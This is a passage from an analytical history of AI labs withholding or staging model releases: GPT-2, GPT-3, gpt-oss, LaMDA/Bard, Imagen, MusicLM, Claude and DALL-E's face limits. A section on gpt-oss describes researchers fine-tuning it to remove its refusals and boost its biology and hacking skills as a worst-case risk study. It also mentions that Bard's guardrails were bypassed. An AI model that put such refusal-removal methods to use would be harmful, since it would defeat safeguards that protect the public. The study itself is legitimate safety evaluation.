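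That cost figure is uncertain. Aaron Gokaslan told Shevlane that the project had used about $500,000 of free computing, most of it wasted on versions that turned out worse, and that someone willing to wait more than a month could train such a model for under $10,000. Google had again supplied the computing. Gokaslan said the company wanted research that showed off its specialised chips, which competed with NVIDIA's. Some of the pressure on OpenAI's restraint therefore came from companies selling computing power, which gained when anyone trained a large model on their hardware.

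In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters that let users choose the style of its text, including the style of a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. The Grover team released its largest generator the same month, on the grounds that similar models were already public.

Other companies also showed restraint. Hugging Face announced in May that it would not publish a larger model before OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 did the same, although it thought OpenAI overestimated the danger of fake news. NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code but not the weights. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but the public still could not download an equivalent model.

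The Brown model became available for download 189 days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI withheld its own full model for another 75 days, although the public could already download a comparable one. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that it kept a model of this quality from malicious users for four to seven months.

### Hype, open science and rehearsal

Many AI researchers had objected to the withholding from the first day, and some dismissed it as a publicity stunt. Shevlane points out that a developer can hardly call its model dangerous without implying it is a breakthrough. OpenAI had also briefed journalists before other scientists, and it was raising money that year as it moved away from being a non-profit. The digital rights group EFF took no side on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticised it for hinting at dangers without giving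 evidence for them.

A second complaint was that secrecy would hurt the people working on defences. Zellers thought that not releasing the model was the biggest danger, because researchers would have no answer when adversaries built better ones. OpenAI had offered his team only a demonstration of one of the smaller withheld versions, which was too little for the research they planned, so they built Grover. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2 and failed to get access. OpenAI's caution about whom to trust with the model therefore helped to produce the copies that undercut its staged release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access to a model. Such a board might have satisfied some of these researchers, and it would have stopped a developer from favouring friendly ones.

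Other critics argued that GPT-2 posed little danger because its text was too unreliable to be of much use to a propagandist and the model was only a modest improvement on existing ones.

OpenAI's defenders often conceded part of this. They argued that the field needed to practise handling dangerous models before it had any, and that GPT-2 was a chance to do so. OpenAI had called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could continue sustainably only if developers considered how people might misuse what they released. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), on the website of the AI teaching group fast.ai, also took the risk seriously, but argued that the hard part of developing a technology is usually showing that something can be done.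 If so, OpenAI had given away a good deal in February just by publishing its results.

In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had been watching websites and forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. Some users there talked about misusing GPT-2, but they seemed to know little about the technology, and the talk had died down by mid-May. Later the staff saw people discussing spam and phishing, but saw nobody writing code for either.

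This is some evidence that amateurs were not about to flood the internet with fake text. It is much weaker evidence about governments and organised criminals, who do not plan on public forums, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The public had also spent most of the nine months with weaker versions. By 5 November, the 774-million-parameter version had been out for 77 days and the Brown model for 75, which is little time to turn a model into a working spam tool. The lack of visible misuse over the nine months could mean that GPT-2 was harmless or that withholding it had worked.

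The record therefore weakly supports the critics who saw little immediate danger. It hardly bears on the rehearsal argument, which never depended on GPT-2 being dangerous. That argument is better tested by whether other developers changed their behaviour, and several did. Besides the companies that followed OpenAI's schedule, Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion parameters in early 2020 and did not publish the weights. The OpenAI employee told Shevlane that Microsoft withheld them because of worries about text generation, though Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers who built the model. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 private that same year, but it was also selling access to that model.

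Clark, who had moved to Anthropic, looked back on the episode in 2024. Willison (2024) quotes him in *GPT-2 five years later* as saying that well-founded forecasts about AI tend to come true eventually, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how severely. Willison noted that by then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

### A planned ending or a lapse

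A restraint lapses when a developer drops it without meeting any condition it had set, or stops enforcing it. It ends as planned when the developer says beforehand how it will lift the restraint and then does roughly that. The distinction matters for judging the effect of competition, because if a restraint was always going to end after nine months, pressure from rivals did not necessarily end it.

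In February OpenAI said it was not releasing the trained model and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. Its staged release plan dates from May, and MIT Technology Review described the May announcement as a revision of OpenAI's stance. In its final post, OpenAI nevertheless wrote that it had kept to its "original staged release plan". Solaiman, who led OpenAI's final report, later defined staged release as taking place over "a predetermined amount of time", but OpenAI never set a time period for GPT-2.

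From May onwards OpenAI had a real plan for staged release. On 20 August it said it expected to release the full model in a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. The Brown students published their model two days later, so it cannot have prompted OpenAI's intention to release. But OpenAI already knew that others had replicated GPT-2, and it had listed the likelihood of replication among the factors behind its May decision. The senior employee later admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models also contributed to the final release. Competition probably made the planned release easier to justify and may have brought it forward.

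The plan's weakness was that OpenAI never said what result would stop the full release. By November its partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 for propaganda, and its own staff had concluded that detectors were not good enough to use alone. OpenAI published the full model anyway, giving weight to the small rise in the credibility of its output, the lack of visible misuse, and useful applications of the smaller versions, such as completing computer code and correcting grammar. Those may well have been good reasons, but nobody outside OpenAI could have predicted the decision from them.

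The withholding of GPT-2 still counts as a planned ending because OpenAI announced each step of the release and published its evidence. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI deleted its ban on military uses without announcing the change.

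## OpenAI's language models without public weights, 2020–2025

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November 2019 and did not publish the weights of another language model until 5 August 2025, when it released two models called gpt-oss. The gap was five years and nine months. In *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI said these were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In between, it had published the weights of other kinds of model, such as Whisper, which transcribes speech.

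OpenAI announced GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, on 11 June 2020 without publishing its weights. Counted from that date, the restriction lasted 1,881 days, a little over five years. It was milder than the restriction on GPT-2 because people could use the new models on OpenAI's servers, though they couldn't run them on their own machines.

### What private weights allow

Besides cutting off customers, a developer with private weights can monitor how people use the model and update its safeguards. In a submission to the US government about open models, OpenAI (2024) gave the example of working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. With published weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware, where OpenAI couldn't monitor them. The example is good evidence that private weights help a developer catch abuse, but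 weaker evidence that the hackers lost much, since they may have switched to another model.

A developer gives up these powers when it publishes the weights. It can train the model beforehand to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can train the refusals away. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues did this to OpenAI's gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They rewarded a copy for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, and found that it could keep its general abilities. OpenAI had also roughly halved several sets of biology text in the training data. That seems to have made little difference, because the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a comparable closed model trained without the cut.

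### GPT-3's waiting list

OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, starting with a free two-month private trial, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). Developers had to request access, and OpenAI reviewed each application built on GPT-3 before it could go live. Reviewers asked who would use it, how people might misuse it and how open-ended it was. They were most wary of products that would let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt. OpenAI's rules also let it cut off applications that did too little to stop users from misusing the model.

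OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights. The income would pay for its research. The models were so large that few organisations apart from big companies could run them. An API would let OpenAI respond to misuse and widen access over time.

In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products, a deal Microsoft (2020) described as exclusive. Other customers still had to join the waiting list, but OpenAI was admitting many of them. By March 2021 developers were using GPT-3 in more than 300 applications, VentureBeat reported.

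OpenAI ended the API's waiting list on 18 November 2021, 525 days after launch, allowing any developer in a supported country to sign up and start experimenting. OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to progress on safeguards, including models that followed instructions better and a free content filter. The company still reviewed applications before they went live and banned uses such as political campaigning. It also banned adult content because its system could not yet reliably separate harmful uses from acceptable ones.

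### Safety and commercial motives

The cost of running GPT-3, which OpenAI cited, explains why it sold access but not why it withheld the weights, since it could have published them and still run the model for customers who lacked the hardware. OpenAI's need for income explains the withholding better, because anyone with the weights could have sold a competing service.

Safety best explains the reviews and the banned uses, because they lost OpenAI customers, although fear of bad publicity could have produced similar rules. The exclusive licence looks commercial. The waiting list is harder to classify, since a company might well limit sign-ups to any expensive, unfinished product. OpenAI had better safeguards by November 2021, but it had not said in advance which safeguards it needed before ending the list, so outsiders cannot tell how much the improvements influenced the timing. Keeping the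 weights private protected both OpenAI's income and its ability to stop abuse, so the safety and commercial motives for that decision are impossible to separate.

OpenAI's leaders were sometimes more open about their motives. Fortune (2024) reported that Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a 2016 email that it would make sense to become less open as the organisation got closer to building AI. When OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about how it had built GPT-4, Sutskever told Fortune (2023) that competition was the main reason and that safety would become an important one as models grew more capable. He was explaining the missing technical details, not the private weights, but companies rarely rank their motives.

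On 1 October 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the board in an email that he wanted to release a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on consumer hardware, and to do it before Stability AI or anyone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new competitors to raise money. Willison (2026) quotes the email, which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

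By then, Altman evidently did not think a GPT-3-level model was too dangerous to publish, yet OpenAI released no open language model for almost three more years. Some of his colleagues may have been more worried, but fear of what GPT-3 could do probably explains little of that delay. The email also suggests that companies may release open models for competitive reasons other than winning customers, since Altman hoped a free model would keep competitors out.

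### DeepSeek and the change of course

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention with R1, an open model that performed well and reportedly cost little to build. On 31 January a Reddit user asked Altman about releasing model weights. He answered that OpenAI was discussing it and that he personally thought "we have been on the wrong side of history here", according to Willison (2025). He added that some colleagues disagreed and that it was not OpenAI's highest priority. When asked whether DeepSeek had changed his plans, he called its model very good and said OpenAI would have a smaller lead than in previous years, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025).

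On 31 March Altman announced that OpenAI would publish an open-weight reasoning model within the year, ActuIA reported. Naveen Rao, an executive at the software company Databricks, argued in Fortune (2025) that such a model would let OpenAI reach customers who did not want to use ChatGPT or the API, such as a financial company that wanted to keep its data on its own systems.

Altman then postponed the model twice. The first delay, in June, was for "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025), so it does not count as restraint on safety grounds. On 11 July, about a week before the new launch date, he postponed it again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. Gizmodo (2025) reported that he gave no new date and wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI released the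 models 25 days later.

The timing suggests that DeepSeek influenced OpenAI's decision to publish weights. Meta and the French company Mistral had already published open language models without prompting OpenAI to follow, but in 2025 DeepSeek's open model came close to OpenAI's best. The larger gpt-oss model nearly matched o4-mini on standard reasoning tests, but OpenAI still kept the weights of its most capable models private.

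### Training gpt-oss to do harm

Before gpt-oss was released, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. They assumed the attacker had expertise in machine learning and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role and trained the larger of the two models using OpenAI's own methods.

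OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web while answering biology questions. Because the model was worst at spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures, OpenAI used another of its models, o3, to insert errors into real procedures and rewarded gpt-oss for finding them. For hacking, OpenAI trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

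The researchers wanted to know whether the altered model would reach "High", a danger level in OpenAI's safety framework. In biology, High means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Nobody can test that directly, so the researchers used written tests of relevant skills. They compared the results with those of o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, and those of open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

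| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | One point better | About equal to Moonshot's Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek's R1 |
| Long answers about making biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
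| Four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points better than R1 with web access |

The altered model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in procedures. In hacking, it did no better than o3 on any test, and neither model could complete a simulated attack on a computer network without hints. The training barely improved the model's results on professional-level challenges, mostly because the model had general weaknesses such as managing its time badly. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve three-quarters of them.

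OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). But outsiders cannot tell how close it came. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's methods, noted that o3 had beaten the expert standard on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, so its classification seemed to depend heavily on the remaining test, on finding errors in procedures. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High in biology, but would not share them. In July it had started treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so the threshold was probably not far above o3.

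METR's review was useful but narrow. OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, including further training on faulty procedures. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, could propose only changes that would take at most 14 working days, and did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI had tested gpt-oss far more thoroughly than GPT-2, but again had not told the public what result would stop the release.

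### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI also defended the release by comparing the model with those people could already download. By this argument, only the harm that existing models don't already allow should count against publishing a new one, so withholding a model protects almost nobody if a similar open model is available.

The study supports this argument fairly well. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss. The comparison with the altered version probably overstated the added danger, because the researchers did not give the rival models the same harmful training. But on the troubleshooting test, even the unaltered gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models, and that test covers hands-on laboratory knowledge that a novice would probably lack.

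Test scores also don't measure how easily people can run a model. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single specialised chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes, which many home computers have. A model no more skilled than its rivals can still reach more people if it runs on cheaper hardware. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that ease of use might matter but did not measure it.

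As with the versions of GPT-2, the argument that a release adds little is weaker for a series of releases, and weaker still when they come from different companies. If ten companies each publish a model that scores three points higher than the best open model before it, each can truthfully say that its model added little, though together they raised the top score by 30 points. The comparison also lets the least cautious company set the standard for everyone else. Wallace and colleagues warned about such a series and wrote that developers should consider a model's total danger as well as what it adds.

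In August 2025 the total danger from hacking looked low, because every model the researchers had tested was well below High. That finding no longer held for closed models by 1 September 2026, when OpenAI, in *Path to Astra*, rated its new model Astra "Critical" for hacking, the level above High.

In 2024, OpenAI told the US government that the most advanced AI capabilities of the time would eventually spread widely. It suggested giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to models with those capabilities so that they could strengthen their defences. If the operators use the time well, withholding a capability can be worthwhile even when substitutes are certain to appear.

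## Chatbots and image models held back by Google and Anthropic, 2021–2023

While OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, Google had a chatbot, LaMDA, that the public could not use. Google presented LaMDA on 18 May 2021 and opened Bard, a chatbot built on it, 672 days later, on 21 March 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT 561 days after the LaMDA presentation. By then Google had let the public try only a few narrow demonstrations, but it opened Bard less than four months later. This is a clearer case than any earlier one of a rival's product ending a restraint, though Google had begun to loosen its limits before ChatGPT appeared.

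### What Google kept back, and why

LaMDA was a language model that Google had trained on dialogue. The Next Web (2021) reported that it held conversations as Pluto and as a paper plane in the demonstration. In its launch post, *LaMDA*, Google worried that such models could absorb biases, mirror hateful speech and repeat misleading information. It also wanted LaMDA's answers to be correct as well as compelling. But it did not say it was withholding the model, or name a standard LaMDA had to meet before release. 9to5Google reported that LaMDA was not yet in any product but that Google meant to use it in Assistant, Search and Workspace. Because Google announced no limit on release, the date of the demonstration is the best starting point for measuring how long the restraint lasted.

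Google was more explicit about its image generators. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan et al., 2022) describes Imagen, which turns random noise into a picture 64 pixels wide, guided by a language model's encoding of the request. Two further models enlarge the picture to 1,024 pixels. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, Imagen scored 7.27 and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 scored 10.39.

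The researchers released neither Imagen's code nor a public demonstration. They feared that people would use such models for harassment and misinformation. Nearly half the training pictures came from a public collection in which auditors had found pornography and racist slurs. Imagen also tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match jobs to Western gender stereotypes. The last reason, that it was worse at drawing people, has as much to do with quality as with safety. Raters asked to pick the more realistic of an Imagen picture and a real photograph chose Imagen's about 39% of the time, and about 44% when the researchers left out pictures of people.

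A month later another Google team described Parti in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) and declined to release its models, code or data. The team added deepfakes to the concerns already raised. It had filtered sexual images out of its main training data, but in a later stage it used the same public collection as the Imagen team because this improved the results. As a consequence, Parti sometimes produced sexual images. The researchers proposed filtering both users' requests and the generated images, and their examples often showed animals, such as wombats and raccoons, instead of people.

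In January 2023, after ChatGPT's launch, Google researchers presented a music generator in *MusicLM* (2023) but wrote that they had "no plans to release models at this point". They were mainly concerned that it might misappropriate musicians' work. To test this, they gave the model up to ten seconds of a training piece, in coded form, and checked whether the five seconds it generated next matched the original. Under 0.2% of the continuations were exact copies, and about 1% were approximate matches. The public could already use two other music generators, Riffusion and Mubert, though listeners preferred MusicLM to both.

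| System | Shown or described | First public access | Form of access | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 18 May 2021 | 25 August 2022 | Three narrow demonstrations in an app, AI Test Kitchen, by sign-up | 464 |
| LaMDA, as Bard | 18 May 2021 | 21 March 2023 | General chatbot, with a waiting list, in the US and UK | 672 |
| Imagen | 23 May 2022 | Announced 2 November 2022 | Two games in the same app, for designing cities and monsters | 163, to the announcement |
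| Parti | 22 June 2022 | None known | None | 1,628 so far |
| MusicLM | 26 January 2023 | 10 May 2023 | The same app, by sign-up | 104 |
| Claude | No announcement; trained in spring 2022 | 14 March 2023 | Chat and API, on request | Roughly 270 to 360 |

The figure for Parti means little, because Google moved on to newer image models. It put one of them, Imagen 2, into Bard on 1 February 2024, 619 days after the first Imagen paper. Google also kept the weights private when it opened MusicLM to users. In August 2023, *A Survey of AI Music Generation Tools and Models* noted that others had begun building open versions from the published design.

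### ChatGPT and the code red

OpenAI put ChatGPT on a free website on 30 November 2022. By 5 December more than a million people had tried it, and Carpenter (2022) was already asking in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution* whether Google should worry.

Google's leaders first defended their caution. At a staff meeting in mid-December, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, its head of AI research, replied that Google faced more "reputational risk" from wrong answers, so it had to move "more conservatively than a small startup". Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* carried CNBC's account of the exchange. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* concluded from the meeting that Google would not release LaMDA yet.

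A week later the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Hemmadi (2022), in *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance*, summarised the story on 21 December and placed the staff meeting in the week before. The exact day of the declaration is not public, so it may have come before the meeting even though it was reported afterwards. 9to5Google's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT as teams reassigned* reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had reassigned teams to build AI products in time for a conference in May. Google also called in its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to discuss strategy (Tabahriti, *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*).

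Pichai announced Bard on 6 February 2023 as an "experimental" service running on LaMDA (test launch covered in Fortune, 2023). The next day, Microsoft unveiled a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Google opened a waiting list for Bard on 21 March and dropped the list at its conference on 10 May, where it also opened MusicLM. By then, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google*, the code red required every major Google service with over a billion users to include generative AI within months.

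These dates are good evidence that competition ends restraint. In the 561 days before ChatGPT, Google let people who signed up try three small LaMDA demonstrations, one of which was supposed to talk only about dogs. Claude, Bard and MusicLM opened between 104 and 161 days after ChatGPT. For Bard, at least, the reassignment of teams is evidence that ChatGPT prompted the release, which the dates alone cannot show.

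But the existence of a substitute had not been enough to change Google's policy. After OpenAI dropped GPT-3's waiting list in November 2021, Google kept LaMDA inside for another nine months before allowing even the small demonstrations. The difference in December 2022 was that large numbers of ordinary people were using a rival's chatbot for things they used to ask Google. Amazon never faced that kind of loss over facial recognition, which may be why its limit survived.

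Google was also loosening its limits before ChatGPT's release. It announced the Imagen games four weeks earlier, though by then DALL-E 2 was open to everyone and Stability AI had published Stable Diffusion's weights. In October 2025 Pichai said that without ChatGPT Google would "probably" have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", NDTV reported. If so, ChatGPT brought Bard's launch forward by only months. But Pichai has an interest in saying this, and it doesn't fit well with how slowly Google had moved until then.

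### What had improved by March 2023

Google had worked on LaMDA's safety well before ChatGPT. Google Research's *LaMDA* describes how the system wrote several candidate replies, discarded those a classifier scored as unsafe, and picked the best of the rest. Google also trained it to look up facts in an outside source before answering, an approach the researchers called "very early work".

Pichai later said that LaMDA had not had enough reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to the Indian news site LatestLY. In this safeguard, which OpenAI had used on ChatGPT, people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Pichai also recalled that the internal version of LaMDA was "a lot more toxic", the marketing news site PPC Land reported. Google may well have made it less toxic by March 2023, but outsiders could not compare the two versions.

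There is less sign of progress on factual accuracy. In February an advertisement for Bard showed it making a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. In early March the head of the project assured staff that Bard was "not search", as Mollman (2023) reported in *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*. About two weeks after Bard opened, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that people could easily get around its guardrails and make it produce misinformation, according to Fortune (2023). Google had recently moved Bard from LaMDA to a larger model, PaLM.

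This test shows that the problem Google had identified in 2021 was still there, but not that Bard was worse than ChatGPT. A campaign group looking for failures will usually find some. Google mostly managed the problem with a waiting list and warnings, which it could have done a year earlier.

MusicLM's release was more consistent with the stated reason for withholding it. The public version refused requests that named particular artists or asked for vocals, which directly addressed part of the concern about copying musicians. Even so, Google released it 104 days after saying it had "no plans" to do so.

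### Reputation, cost and search revenue

In October 2023, at a federal antitrust trial over Google's dominance of search, Google and the Justice Department agreed that the company had held back its chatbot technology but disagreed about why (Alba and Nylen, 2023, *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*). Prabhakar Raghavan, Google's head of search, testified that releasing it had been "not quite yet responsible" because of concerns about "factuality and toxicity". The Justice Department argued that Google had been protecting its monopoly, and that its quick response to Microsoft proved it.

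Speed is weak evidence, since a company with a nearly finished product can launch it quickly whatever its reason for waiting. What Google chose to release is more useful evidence. It had been putting machine learning into search since 2015, including language models that improved the page of links and advertisements, but it held back LaMDA, which might have replaced that page. This favours the Justice Department, and Google had a large business to protect, as the headline of Fortune's *Inside Google’s scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business* shows. But Google also withheld Imagen, Parti and MusicLM, none of which competed with search in any obvious way. Fear of losing search revenue may explain much of the wait for LaMDA, but it can't explain everything Google withheld.

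Cost was also an obstacle, because running a large model for every word of every answer is expensive at the scale of Google's search traffic. *Do Large Language Models Threaten Google?*, a letter by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, accepted that chatbots could disrupt Google's business but pointed to hurdles. Google launched Bard on a lighter version of LaMDA that needed less computing power. Cost helps to explain that choice of model, but not why the work became urgent in December.

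Reputation explains more, but it is difficult to separate from safety because a false or abusive answer harms both the user and the brand. Pichai said in 2025 that Google had faced a greater reputational risk than OpenAI, according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. ChatGPT changed the risks for Google, although it fixed none of LaMDA's flaws. Once millions of people had seen a chatbot make things up and kept using it, releasing a flawed chatbot became less risky for Google, while the risk of not having one grew. This is probably the main way a rival's launch weakened the restraint.

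Pichai and Brin still explain Google's delay differently. Pichai maintained in 2026 that Google chose to wait because its systems were not reliable enough, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). Brin (2025) said at a Stanford event, *Google Origins and AI Futures*, that Google "for sure messed up" by investing too little and not taking AI seriously enough. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes him more fully, including his remark that Google was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things". Brin's account is less flattering to Google and so a little more believable. It also implies that some of the delay was neglect, which should not count as restraint.

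Google remained competitive despite waiting. In December 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a code red over Google's Gemini, the successor to Bard (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). By May 2026, Gemini had 900 million regular users, according to *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Few other developers could have recovered from a late start, because few have Google's money or its existing customers.

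### Why Anthropic waited with Claude

Anthropic did not disclose that it had held back Claude until it had started releasing the model. On 8 March, it wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said it had since started to release Claude because the best public models had narrowed Claude's lead. Six days later, it opened Claude more widely, to people and companies that requested access.

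Anthropic held Claude back mainly to avoid speeding up AI development by showing others what was possible, rather than, like Google, out of worry that its chatbot would insult people or get facts wrong. It generally avoided publishing work on making models more capable for the same reason. On that logic, a rival's launch is a legitimate condition for release, because a company cannot set off a race by showing what people have already seen. Anthropic also argued that it needed to work with the most advanced models, since some dangers might appear only in them, and to learn how to build safety research into real products.

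If this account is right, the release of ChatGPT removed Anthropic's reason for holding back. By waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to launch a popular chatbot before OpenAI did, assuming that the 2022 version was good enough to sell.

Matuschak, a designer and researcher, objected in notes on the essay that Anthropic had not discussed the incentives of its founders, funders and staff, who would all face strong pressure to accelerate. Other critics pointed out that although the gap had narrowed, Claude still seemed, by Anthropic's own description, to be ahead of what the public could use, so releasing it could push rivals to hurry. OpenAI weakened that objection by releasing GPT-4 on the same day, 14 March, but Anthropic had already started deploying Claude by then.

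A company that only wanted customers would also have launched soon after ChatGPT showed there was a market. Anthropic's explanation would be much easier to test if the company had published the condition in 2022, when it decided to wait. In the same essay, it promised outsiders clearer commitments about when it would develop more capable models, and it published the first later in 2023.

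## Real faces and public figures in image generators, 2022–2026

Google kept Imagen private in 2022, but OpenAI let a small group of outsiders try its image generator, DALL-E 2, from 6 April and restricted what they could do with faces. OpenAI's automatic block on uploading photographs of real people lasted 90 days, and its block on generating pictures of public figures lasted almost three years. For most of those three years, however, anyone could make such pictures with a rival's free model.

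### Four limits on faces

OpenAI set separate limits on sharing realistic faces, uploading photographs of real people, generating images of private individuals and generating images of public figures. It began by asking early users not to share photorealistic images containing faces. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) linked this request to biases that DALL-E 2 had picked up from its training data. The other limits had more to do with deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people.

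On 21 June 2022 OpenAI began letting DALL-E 2 users share realistic faces of invented people. It also tightened two other limits, making it harder to produce the faces of real people. According to *New DALL-E content sharing policy*, a notice on OpenAI's user forum, DALL-E 2 would now reject uploads containing realistic faces and any attempt to create the likeness of a public figure. Until then it had blocked only likenesses of prominent politicians, as Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People* also reported. The date comes from a tester's post reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces*.

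An image model can draw a film star from a name because its training data contains many captioned pictures of that person, but the data usually contains few or none of a private individual. To fake a picture of a neighbour, a user normally has to supply a photograph, so the upload block gave private people much of their protection. OpenAI wrote in *DALL·E now available in beta* (July 2022) that it also used "advanced techniques" to prevent photorealistic faces of real individuals, but it did not explain them.

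| Limit | Began | First relaxation | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing photorealistic faces | 6 April 2022 | 21 June 2022 | 76 |
| Uploading photographs of real people | 21 June 2022 | 19 September 2022 | 90 |
| Generating a private person | By 20 July 2022 | 19 September 2022, from an uploaded photograph and with the person's consent | At least 61 |
| Generating a public figure | 21 June 2022, and earlier for leading politicians | 25 March 2025 | 1,008 |

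Face uploads returned 166 days after DALL-E 2's launch, but the block was shorter than that, because OpenAI described it as a new measure in the June notice.

### How OpenAI enforced the limits

OpenAI applied safeguards at several stages. Before training DALL-E 2, it removed the most explicit pictures from the training data so that the model would learn less about nudity and violence. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explained that the company's broad filters for sexual imagery had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women and made the model less likely to draw women. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI relaxed those filters and relied more on narrower ones. Removing explicit pictures does not stop a model from learning what a particular politician looks like.

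The later stages therefore mattered more for real people. Text filters checked each request, and an image classifier checked uploaded photographs for realistic faces. Automated systems also flagged suspicious images for human reviewers. In the first six weeks users created more than 3 million images, and OpenAI flagged fewer than 0.05% of those they downloaded or shared publicly. Reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations and closed the accounts responsible. Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million, that would be at most about 1,500 flagged images and 450 confirmed violations.

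These numbers are low, but the early users were a selected group who knew OpenAI was watching them. The figures also leave out anything the filters missed.

### Stable Diffusion and the return of face uploads

On 22 August 2022 Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which did roughly what DALL-E 2 did. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* offered it under a licence that allowed commercial use. The model needed about 6.9 gigabytes of video memory, so it could run on a good gaming computer. It came with a safety classifier that users could adjust or remove. Four days before the release, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) pointed out that the model lacked DALL-E 2's filters against images of public figures. People used a leaked copy to make pornography, including fake nude pictures of celebrities, according to Silicon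 Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces* (2022).

OpenAI allowed face uploads on 19 September, four weeks after Stable Diffusion's public release. In an email to users, quoted by Gizmodo, it said many of them missed trying out hairstyles on themselves and editing the backgrounds of family photographs. A reconstructive surgeon had been using DALL-E 2 to show patients possible results, and filmmakers wanted to edit scenes with people in them. OpenAI also said its filters had become better at rejecting sexual, violent and political content, with fewer false alarms.

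OpenAI had replaced a block on all realistic faces with a rule that users must have the consent of anyone whose picture they uploaded, backed by filters meant to catch the worst results. Verdict doubted that OpenAI could enforce the consent rule. That doubt was reasonable, because a photograph does not show whether the person in it agreed to the upload.

Verdict linked the change to competition from Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, image generators with fewer restrictions. The timing fits, but OpenAI had been widening access since May and had received requests from users. OpenAI had not said in June what would lead it to lift the block, and it seems not to have published any test of the improved filters in September. Competition probably contributed, but it's hard to say how much.

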